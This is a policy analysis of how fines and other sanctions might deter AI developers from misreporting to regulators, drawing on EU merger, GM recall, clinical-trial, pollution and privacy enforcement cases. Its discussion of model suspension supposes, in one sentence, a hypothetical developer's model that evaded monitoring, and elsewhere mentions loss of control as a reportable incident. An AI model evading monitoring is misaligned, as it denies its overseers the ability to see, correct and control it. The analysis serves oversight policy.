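Fines have reduced violations where officials can measure compliance and punish companies regularly, as at American paper mills in the 1990s. The record on false or late reports by very large companies is less encouraging, because in the best-known cases the fine was a tiny share of revenue and the authority usually learned the truth by luck. Researchers do not appear to have measured whether fines make large companies' reports more truthful.

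The table shows four cases in which the offense was the report itself.

| Company and year of penalty | Misreporting | Penalty | Legal maximum | Annual revenue | Penalty as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | False statements in a merger review | €110 million | 1 percent of turnover, about €250 million | About €25 billion (2016) | 0.4 percent |
| General Electric, 2019 | False statement in a merger notification | €52 million | 1 percent of turnover, €1.03 billion | €103 billion (2018) | 0.05 percent |
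| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | Research project withheld in a merger review | €7.5 million | 1 percent of turnover | About $2.8 billion (2014, before its takeover) | About 0.3 percent |
| General Motors, 2014 | Safety defect reported about 20 months late | $35 million | $35 million | $156 billion (2014) | 0.02 percent |

### False answers in EU merger reviews

Large companies need the European Commission's approval before they merge in Europe, and they must describe their products and plans in a notification form. The Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer, even a careless one. The AI Act's cap for model providers is 3 percent of turnover.

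When Facebook notified the European Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically, and it repeated this in reply to a question from the Commission. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (European Commission, 2017) states that this was already technically possible and that Facebook staff knew it. The problem became apparent in August 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities.

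When it set the fine, the Commission took into account that Facebook had admitted the infringements and waived some of its procedural rights. The approval of the takeover stood because officials had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible. Facebook kept WhatsApp, and the fine was about 0.6 percent of the purchase price, which Rappler, a news site, put at $19 billion.

General Electric (GE) notified the European Commission in January 2017 that it was buying LM Wind Power, a maker of turbine blades. GE stated that it was developing no offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model, but it was developing a 12-megawatt turbine and already marketing it. Nine days after the filing, a customer wrote to the Commission unprompted and described what GE had told it about those plans. According to the Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019), officials would probably not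 have discovered the error without that letter. GE withdrew the notification, filed a corrected one 11 days later and received unconditional approval in March. The Commission later fined GE about 3.5 percent of the €1.5 billion purchase price reported in Bloomberg's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info*.

GE argued that its mistake was inadvertent and that it had relied on its lawyers. The Commission found it negligent because the form's questions were explicit, GE had completed many such forms, and officials had asked about its turbines repeatedly. GE's representative had also signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of fines. Largely the same argument would apply to an AI developer that gave a false answer to a formal request, because such requests must state their purpose and warn of fines.

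The third company, Sigma-Aldrich, supplied laboratory chemicals. In 2015 the German company Merck was buying it, and the two agreed to sell part of its business to Honeywell to win approval. Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *EC fines Sigma-Aldrich for non-disclosure* reports that Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose iCap, a research project closely linked to that business, even in reply to specific questions. Honeywell completed its purchase in December and complained that iCap should have been included. The trustee monitoring the sale passed the complaint to the European Commission in February 2016. The Commission also accused Merck but dropped those objections in 2020, according to A&L Goodbody's *€7.5m fine for providing misleading/incorrect information during EU merger control procedure*. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich in 2021, more than five years after the complaint.

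The Facebook fine came too late to deter the other two companies. Sigma-Aldrich gave its answers in 2015 and GE filed its form in January 2017, four months before the Commission fined Facebook. Until then, companies had little reason to fear a fine, because the merger rules that applied before 2004 capped such fines at €50,000 and the Commission had fined nobody for a false answer under the newer rules. *The European Commission Fines General Electric EUR 52 Million* (Girardet, Viala and colleagues, 2019) describes a significant shift toward heavier fines. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nothing but the truth* lists only Facebook and GE as cases before Sigma-Aldrich's since 2004, a period in which the Commission reviewed thousands of mergers. Companies may have filed honestly after 2017, or officials may have missed false filings.

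The GE case is a useful guide to how the Commission might set fines under the AI Act. The Commission could have fined GE €1.03 billion but chose about 5 percent of that, after considering GE's arguments about the value of the deal and the size of the wind business. At the same fraction of the maximum, the fine would be about $600 million for Alphabet and about $7 million for Anthropic. Article 101 also requires proportionality, so a fine may be lower than the cap of 3 percent of turnover.

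The Commission also treats a false merger filing as an infringement that is complete when the company submits it. This supports the view that the five-year limit on fining a company for a false answer about a model would run from the day the company sent the answer.

Merger control also differs from AI notification in other ways. GE corrected its notification quickly because it could not complete the purchase without approval, whereas a developer does not need the Commission's approval to train a model. GE also had to tell customers about its turbine to sell it, but a developer has no such reason to tell customers about an alarming test of a model it uses only internally. The Commission observed in the GE decision that companies are often the only source of information about their secret research projects, and this applies even more strongly to AI.

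### What General Motors paid for a late report

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, which could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. By the spring of 2012, GM's investigators and some of its supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could stop airbags from inflating. GM told NHTSA about 20 months later, in February 2014, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). Meanwhile, GM staff twice gave the regulator incomplete and misleading presentations about how promptly the company dealt with safety problems.

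In May 2014, GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) announced as a record. GM took in that much revenue about every two hours.

Without the cap on a "related series of violations", GM's penalty could have reached $15.3 billion. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its settlement with GM, states that the law allowed up to $7,000 per violation and counted each vehicle separately, and the recall covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. SB 53 has no cap on a series of violations, but its penalties remain small because a developer files only a handful of documents.

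NHTSA also charged GM $7,000 a day for answering its questions late, which would have come to $616,000 over 88 days if GM had used all the time the settlement gave it. A daily penalty puts pressure on a company of that size only if the daily amount is large.

The Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the cap from $35 million to $300 million. Congress raised it to $105 million and tripled the maximum penalty per violation to $21,000. Both increases took effect in March 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice of Increase in Civil Penalty* (2016). The cap had already doubled shortly before the GM settlement, from $17.35 million at the end of 2012 to $35 million in October 2013, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Maximum Civil Penalties on the Rise* (2012) anticipated. The $105 million cap is less than six hours of GM's 2014 revenue.

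GM paid far more under other laws. In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged it with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal material facts from NHTSA. They agreed to defer the prosecution for three years if GM admitted the facts, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* (2015) reports that GM set aside another $575 million on the same day to settle most of the civil lawsuits, and that prosecutors had charged no employees. The penalty for the late report was about 2 percent of the combined total of that penalty, the forfeiture and the settlement money.

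The prosecutors relied on GM's deception of its customers and a federal agency. The federal false-statement law would ordinarily not cover an AI developer that lied only to California. Prosecutors also had evidence of deaths, 15 of which GM had acknowledged, while a false summary of laboratory tests may never have an identifiable victim.

Carmakers may have become quicker to admit defects after the penalties. GM recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014, and the American car industry set a record for recalls that year, according to Michigan Public (2015). But GM was also facing a criminal investigation, congressional hearings and lawsuits, so the effect of the $35 million penalty can't be isolated.

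Earlier fines on other carmakers did not stop GM from staying silent for 20 months. In the five years up to the GM settlement, NHTSA obtained $124.5 million in penalties for late reports, about $90 million of it from other cases. The higher cap did not end the problem either. In November 2024, Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million after NHTSA accused it of recalling cars with faulty cameras too slowly and giving the agency incomplete information.

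Car defects leave evidence that outsiders can collect, such as crashes, owners' complaints and broken parts. By 2013, a lawyer for the family of a woman who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt had learned that GM had changed the design of the ignition switch without changing its part number. NHTSA had the authority to investigate and years of crash reports, but it missed the defect, which was in GM's files. It examined the airbag failures in 2007 and again in 2010, and each time decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. An AI authority looking for a concealed test result would normally have much less evidence to start from.

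### Clinical trials and a fine that nobody pays

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to submit the results within a year of completion. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day, which the government adjusts for inflation. The daily fine starts only if the sponsor has not corrected the violation within 30 days of a formal notice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A sponsor that waited another year would owe up to $3.65 million for a single trial, more than three times California's cap for one violation by an AI developer.

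This penalty is severe on paper, but Al-Faruque reported that the FDA's tracking page listed no fines in the five years before April 2026.

Many sponsors do not comply. The FDA said in 2026 that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not say which years it examined or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices. The figure also counts only missing results, not late or false ones.

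Reporting of clinical trial results seems to have improved substantially without fines. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that sponsors had submitted results for 38 percent of trials, and on time for 13 percent. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due after a clearer federal rule took effect, and found that sponsors had submitted results for 64 percent, and on time for 41 percent. The studies used different methods and samples, so the figures are not an exact trend. The clearer rule probably helped, and so did researchers who published the names of sponsors with missing results.

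DeVito and colleagues also found that companies reported more reliably than universities and hospitals, and that sponsors with many trials reported much more reliably than those with few. This could be good news for AI regulators, because all large frontier developers are companies with legal departments. Two lawyers suggested to Al-Faruque that some trial sponsors don't know the rules or forget the deadline. That excuse is less plausible for a company that trains frontier models. But pharmaceutical companies developed their reporting routines over hundreds of filings, whereas an AI developer files a few summaries a year and may report a critical incident only once.

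A letter about a specific trial can work without a fine. Ramachandran and colleagues (2021) found that most recipients of the FDA's preliminary notices submitted the missing results, typically within weeks. The agency sent only a few dozen of these notices in eight years. On March 30, 2026, it sent gentler reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. If all of those trials were in violation and incurring daily fines, their sponsors would together owe at least $30 million a day. The reminders did not trigger these fines because they were not formal notices.

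In the latest known enforcement, the FDA also sent two noncompliance letters, to Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Russo adds that the FDA can take further action if a company does nothing within 30 days.

The FDA can send these letters because sponsors register a trial near its start, so the agency knows that results should follow and can see when they don't. California has no comparable list of the risk assessments a developer has carried out, so it could send a similar letter about a missing quarterly summary but not about an unreported assessment. In Europe, a notification that a company is training a very large model could serve the same purpose as trial registration, because the Commission would know which model to ask about later.

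### What happened after fines at paper mills

Case studies cannot show how companies would have behaved without a fine. Pollution research comes closer because officials have monthly data on hundreds of similar factories, only some of which were fined.

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied large American pulp and paper mills. It compared how often mills exceeded their water pollution limits after state or federal authorities had fined a mill in the same state with how often they did so when there had been no such fine. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. For example, a rate of three violations per 100 readings would fall to about one.

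Almost all of this improvement came from the regulator's reputation. Managers of other mills saw the fine and concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. In Becker's terms, the fine raised their estimate of p, the probability of punishment, although the maximum fine stayed the same. Warning letters and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

The mill and clinical-trial studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A trial sponsor can satisfy the FDA by uploading results it already has, while a mill may have to spend money on equipment or change how it operates. Similarly, a letter might be enough to get a forgotten form from an AI developer, but much less effective when an honest answer would delay a profitable model.

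The effect on other companies could be stronger in AI because there are so few frontier developers that each would study the first fine on a competitor. How much they learned from it would depend on how the authority discovered the violation. If the Commission found a false test result through routine record checks, other developers would expect it to check their records too, but if a customer happened to report it, they might conclude only that the competitor was unlucky.

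These results may overstate the effect of fines. Authorities do not fine mills at random, and a state may impose a fine when violations are unusually frequent and likely to fall anyway. The data also came from the mills' own monthly reports, so if a mill responded to a fine by falsifying its readings, its violations would appear to fall. Knowingly making a false statement in such a report is a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Inspectors can also sample the water themselves, but the California Office of Emergency Services cannot do anything similar with an AI model.

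### What inspections add

Inspections can change behavior even when no fine follows. Magat and Viscusi (1990) found that an inspection reduced the pollution that American paper mills discharged by about 20 percent. Laplante and Rilstone (1996) found that inspections and the threat of them reduced it by about 28 percent at mills in Quebec. They also found that inspections led mills to report their discharges more regularly, which makes their study one of the few to measure reporting.

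Better evidence comes from experiments in which officials choose whom to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied random workplace safety inspections in California, comparing each inspected workplace with a similar one that was eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' safety logs, partly because inspections can change how carefully employers keep those logs. An AI authority would need a similar independent source to know whether better reports meant safer models.

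An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce false pollution reports. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned some factories an auditor paid from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and later in the experiment auditors earned more for accurate work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than auditors chosen by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The factories were far smaller than AI companies, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's abilities. But Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat did before the experiment, and it does not require anyone to repeat the tests.

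*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of many studies of corporate crime, looking separately at laws, punishments, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punishment alone did not have a clear deterrent effect on average. Regular inspections with some education or cooperation looked more promising, and combining several methods worked best. The review covered offenses as different as pollution and fraud, and the studies varied in quality, so its averages cannot predict how a developer would respond to a particular AI law. They do suggest that the European Commission, which can ask questions, test a model and impose a fine, is more likely to deter misreporting than a state that can only sue afterwards.

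### Does a larger fine deter more?

There is less evidence about the effect of a fine's size, since legislatures rarely change it without changing other things too. Stafford (2002) studied one such case, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency sharply increased its penalties for hazardous waste violations in 1991. Violations fell afterward, but by much less than the penalties had risen.

Research on ordinary criminals also finds that the likelihood of being caught usually matters more than the severity of the punishment. One reason is that people and companies may not think much about a penalty they don't expect to pay. This conflicts with the simplest version of Becker's model, in which doubling the fine deters exactly as much as doubling the probability of being caught.

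The size of the penalty could still matter for AI. The companies Stafford studied already faced penalties that could hurt them, but California's $1 million cap could fail to deter even if punishment were certain. Raising a trivial fine to a meaningful one could have a larger effect than raising an already meaningful one, although these studies did not test this.

### Fines on large technology companies

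Studies of technology companies mostly concern privacy, and many measure share prices instead of conduct. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) measured conduct, following more than 27,000 popular websites around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. The law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover. A week after it took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics services, for visitors from the EU. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising providers, which regulators were scrutinizing most closely.

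The maximum fine was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why compliance faded in one area and lasted in another. Differences in scrutiny are a plausible explanation, although advertising providers may have differed in other ways too. The AI Act's fines became available in August 2026. Developers could also start out careful and relax if no enforcement follows.

A modest fine can change the behavior of a very large company when the violation is easy to see. In January 2022, France's data protection authority announced a €150 million fine against Google because refusing tracking cookies took more clicks than accepting them. The fine was less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. The authority also threatened to fine Google €100,000 a day if it didn't fix the problem within three months. Google introduced a "reject all" button that April. Anyone could check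 for the button by visiting the website, but checking whether an AI company has reported every test requires access to the company's internal records.

Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 was 33 times as large as the French fine on Google, before converting euros to dollars. It came to about 9 percent of the company's revenue in the previous year, three times the percentage the AI Act allows. Facebook had already warned investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, so the rise of nearly 2 percent in its share price on the day the press reported the deal does not prove that the penalty did not hurt the company. In 2023 the commission accused Facebook of violating the order that resulted from the settlement, and the company disputed the accusation.

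The regulator's complaints continued after the $5 billion penalty and the order, but the case cannot show what the company would have done without them.

### Do investors and customers punish misreporting?

The risk to its reputation might deter a company that could easily pay the fine. Ford and colleagues (2023) examined share prices after authorities announced fines under the EU's data protection law. Over three days, prices fell by about 1 percent relative to their normal movement, and in almost every case the lost market value far exceeded the fine. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 1 percent fall from that value would be $17.5 billion, more than 100 times its current maximum EU fine.

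However, investors react very differently depending on whom a company has deceived or harmed, so AI reporting fines may not all have this effect. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied American companies that had published false accounts. The companies' reputational losses, measured by share prices, were more than seven times their total legal penalties. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found that British financial companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times their penalties when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but found no measurable loss when it had harmed other people.

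Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) reached a similar conclusion about pollution. When companies violated environmental laws, their market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, so there was little sign of an additional loss from damaged reputation. A possible reason is that the neighbors who suffer from pollution may never buy anything from the company.

Misreporting about AI could belong in either group. A customer who bought a model because of a false safety report would have a reason to leave, and so would an investor who had relied on it. But the reports the state laws require mainly concern catastrophic risks, which threaten the general public, and many of the filings are confidential. Customers might care less about a lie to an emergency management agency than about a price increase. GM's US sales rose 5.3 percent in 2014, the year it admitted failing to report a deadly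 defect on time.

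## Which other sanctions might deter misreporting, and at what cost?

Lawmakers could deter more profitable kinds of misreporting by tying the penalty to a company's size, the length of its delay or the profit it made, or by punishing executives personally. General laws already allow some of these sanctions, but an authority would need new legislation to use most of them routinely against AI developers. But heavy penalties can lead companies to file masses of useless reports, and if an honest report can stop a model's release, a company has more reason to lie.

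| Sanction | What present law allows | What would need new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Cap based on turnover | 3 percent in the EU | Any such cap in US AI laws |
| Daily penalty | $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Daily penalties for late incident reports and risk summaries; in the EU, for refusing to answer questions about a model |
| Surrender of profits | Possible under California's older consumer law | The same remedy in the AI laws themselves |
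| Personal liability | Prosecution of a person who knowingly lies to a federal agency or files a false document in New York | Compulsory certification by a senior executive, except perhaps in New York |
| Court order | Available under general business laws | An express power in the state AI laws |
| Suspension of a model | The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw one | A similar power for US authorities |
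| Loss of government contracts | US agencies can exclude dishonest companies | Automatic exclusion for misreporting |

### A cap based on turnover

American penalty laws usually set a fixed sum, but some tie the penalty to sales. Federal sentencing guidelines start the calculation of a price-fixing fine at 20 percent of the sales that the cartel affected. Senator Ron Wyden's Mind Your Own Business Act of 2019, a privacy bill that Congress never passed, would have allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's annual revenue.

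A US law could also avoid the time lag that keeps Anthropic's maximum EU fine at about $138 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers nationally, recalculates each company's revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months every month. The bill uses these figures only to decide which companies it covers, but a legislature could update a penalty cap in the same way. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $1 billion.

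A company's total sales may have little to do with the violation. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet a 3 percent cap would expose it to a fine of up to $12 billion for a false report about one model. A fine that large is unlikely, since the Commission fined General Electric only about 5 percent of the maximum. A legislature could tie the cap more closely to the violation by basing it on what the company spends on AI.

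An American agency probably could not impose such a fine by itself, as the Commission does. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the federal securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. A federal penalty for false AI reports would resemble that one. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the government to sue in court, but that would be slower.

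### Penalties that grow by the day

Three bills would fine developers by the day. One, the FRONTIER Act, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes another, a state bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0, with a daily maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

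The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set a minimum daily fine instead. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over source code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply would owe "not less than $1,000,000 per day". The bill sets no maximum, makes no exception for honest mistakes and does not specify who would impose the fine.

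The table shows what a company could owe for a 40-day delay.

| Law or bill | Type of delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, most likely reading | Late incident report | Up to $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Late incident report | Up to $40 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Late filing, first violation | Up to $40 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Late filing, later violation | Up to $120 million |
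| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Materials withheld from the testing program | At least $40 million |

Even these amounts would put little daily pressure on the largest companies. A company with $65 billion of annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day, so $1 million is less than 0.6 percent of that. At the 5 percent rate that the EU now allows for some AI systems, it would owe almost $9 million a day.

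Daily penalties work best when the authority already knows something is missing. They could also apply to an undiscovered lie if a court held that the violation continued until the company corrected it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lie that lasted three years could then cost the company $1.1 billion. But a company that came forward after 200 days of silence could owe up to $200 million, so the law would need to forgive most of the penalty for companies that correct their reports before an investigation begins.

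### Giving up the profits

A court can order a company to surrender what it gained by breaking the law. US securities law allows this remedy, called disgorgement, against companies that mislead investors, and California is seeking OpenAI's profits under the state's older consumer law. The amount grows with the gain, so the legislature does not have to guess the right maximum.

Disgorgement cannot deter misreporting by itself unless punishment is certain, because a company that is caught loses only what it gained from the false report. Suppose Larkfield could gain $50 million from a false report and has a 10 percent chance of being punished. A fine alone would have to exceed $500 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. If the court also took the $50 million, the fine would still have to exceed $450 million.

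Profits from a false AI report would also be hard to calculate. If Larkfield hid a test result and released its model a month early, the court would have to estimate how many customers would have waited and how many would have chosen a rival. In securities cases, courts accept a reasonable estimate from the government and then expect the company to show why the estimate is wrong. An AI law could adopt that rule.

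Disgorgement also raises the problem of who would receive the money. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited disgorgement to net profits and held that it should generally go to victims, but a false summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services may have no identifiable victim. A legislature could instead let courts set a civil penalty at a multiple of the estimated gain, which would avoid that problem and deter more.

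### Executives who sign the reports

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is willful.

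This sanction could address cases where a Larkfield lawyer signs a report without knowing about a worse test result. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the executives must also certify that they have set up internal controls and recently evaluated them. A similar certificate for AI reports could require Larkfield's chief executive to confirm that every testing team had submitted its results. She would then have a personal reason to ask the second team about its 55 percent result before the company reported only the 30 percent one.

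The UK's Online Safety Act uses a narrower form of personal liability. The regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request. If the company commits the offense of giving false information, the named manager can go to prison for up to two years if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

PYMNTS reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify filings. New York might be able to require this without the bill. The Department of Financial Services already makes banks and insurers file an annual cybersecurity certificate signed by their highest-ranking executive, and its new AI office can adopt rules. The cybersecurity form lets a company admit that it has not complied, so an executive can sign it honestly even when something is wrong.

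New York can also prosecute individuals under existing law. Knowingly giving a public office a document that contains false information is a misdemeanor, and doing so to defraud the state is a felony. From January 2027, these crimes could cover a false risk summary, even though the RAISE Act provides only civil penalties.

Punishing an executive for a false certification still requires proof of what that person knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the health company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under Sarbanes-Oxley's certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in the fraud. Executives may also protect themselves by demanding signed assurances from dozens of subordinates, which costs money and takes time. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, so certification would suit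 quarterly summaries better than first incident reports. A company could file quickly and certify a fuller account later.

The FRONTIER Act would require outside auditors and evaluators to sign their findings, but it would not require the developer's executives to sign. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would punish employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards, neither of which is misreporting.

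### Court orders

An injunction can require a company to take specific steps, such as repeating a test or giving an investigator the original records. If the company disobeys, the state no longer has to argue about what a vague statute requires, because the judge can compare the company's conduct with the order.

A Federal Trade Commission order can make a second violation much more expensive. The law allows penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of such an order, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly breaking an order it had accepted in 2012.

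SB 53's penalty clause does not mention an injunction, so California has to use other laws to get one. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General seek injunctions, and would let state attorneys general do the same if they chose to receive reports under it. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the new bill would let the state's Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

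Judges have little experience of testing AI models, and they normally issue an order only after a violation. A judge can make up for this inexperience by appointing an independent monitor, like the one General Motors accepted after its ignition-switch scandal. A monitor with access to Larkfield's records could compare each new report with the tests behind it, which would make another lie easier to detect. However, Larkfield would have to pay the monitor and trust an outsider with its secrets.

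### Suspending a model

Suspending a model's sale could cost a company more than any fine the state laws allow. A one-month suspension of a model that would add $10 billion to annualized revenue could cost about $375 million in profit, the same as delaying its release by a month.

Under American drug law, misreporting can lead to suspension. The Food and Drug Administration can withdraw its approval of a drug if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. In 2009, after finding falsified data at a factory owned by the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy, the agency stopped reviewing applications that relied on the factory's data. Ranbaxy could not sell the new products it had planned to make there until it had regained the agency's confidence.

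The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a similar link for AI by barring a developer from deploying a model unless it had joined the testing program and supplied the requested materials. But "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company that withheld test records could still use the model internally.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not avoid it by renaming a copy. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for ten years.

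These orders depend on whether a model is dangerous, not on whether the company was honest, so they could encourage misreporting. If Larkfield truthfully reported that its model had evaded monitoring, the government could use the report as evidence for a suspension. Hiding the result might save the company $375 million. If the law suspended models only when a company lied or withheld records, telling the truth would keep the model on sale. A government that wants to be able to suspend models on either ground needs a good way to detect lies. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring licensed outside evaluators to assess the largest developers' models at least every six months and giving them access to those developers' unredacted records.

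Customers would also suffer from a suspension. A hospital or bank whose software was built on the model might have to find a substitute for the model within days. The Secretary could restrict the model only for particular users or purposes, which would reduce the harm but weaken the deterrent. For misreporting, a ban on new customers until the company handed over its records might be enough.

Proposals differ on who should decide whether to order a restriction. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government halt a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's AI office limit the computing power a company uses for training and automated research. Requiring a judge's approval protects better against political misuse but can take longer than letting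 an official decide.

### Losing government contracts

Federal procurement rules let agencies exclude a company from new contracts, usually for up to three years. One ground is a conviction or civil judgment for making false statements. A California judgment that Larkfield had lied in a risk summary could therefore cost it far more than the $1 million penalty. But exclusion is optional, and its stated purpose is to protect the government rather than to punish the company. If Larkfield had replaced the managers responsible, an agency might let it remain eligible for new contracts.

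If a company lied to win a government contract or get paid under one, the government could also use the False Claims Act. That law allows damages of three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings a successful case can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered, whereas SB 53 offers no reward.

The threat of exclusion from federal contracts would be weaker against a developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers, since it could manage without federal work. There are also so few frontier developers that excluding one might hurt the government, particularly if the military depended on its model. An agency can make exceptions for compelling reasons, but companies may expect one and take the threat less seriously. A narrower rule could exclude a developer only from new contracts for the model it had misreported on.

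### Where the proposals stand

None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both it and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

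The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws by treating loss of control and the theft of model weights as reportable incidents even if nobody is hurt, and by applying its penalties for late incident reports to smaller frontier developers as well. Its rules on false statements are patchier. The bill prohibits developers from knowingly misstating facts in a published transparency report. It also penalizes false information in a disclosure statement, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the very largest developers' reports on their outside assessments. Neither of these two penalties expressly requires proof that the company knew. But the bill has no specific rule against a false incident report or internal-use summary. Section 1001, the federal false-statement law, would probably cover lies in those documents, since developers would send them to the Department of Commerce.

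The bill would also stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. This would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although a state could argue that duties already in force were not new. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic supporters, was reworking it to displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

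Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same month. Support for binding rules does not show which sanction a company would accept, because such rules could carry anything from a modest fine to a power to stop training.

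The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, has no legal sanction. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. In *United States*, a law firm's overview, Tam groups it with the administration's voluntary safeguards. A consumer protection authority could sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that it was keeping its promises under the accord, but a company that said nothing would avoid that risk.

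### The case for modest penalties

A heavy penalty for failing to report can make companies report too much. In Előd Takáts's model of banking, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), banks that fear large fines report harmless transactions along with suspicious ones, and investigators can no longer tell which matter. American banks, casinos, money transfer businesses and other financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Frontier developers are so few that an AI office could probably read every incident report they sent, even if each company sent dozens a year. Long summaries full of trivial risks would be a bigger problem, because a dangerous result is easy to miss in 300 pages. The office could limit this by requiring companies to put their most serious findings first.

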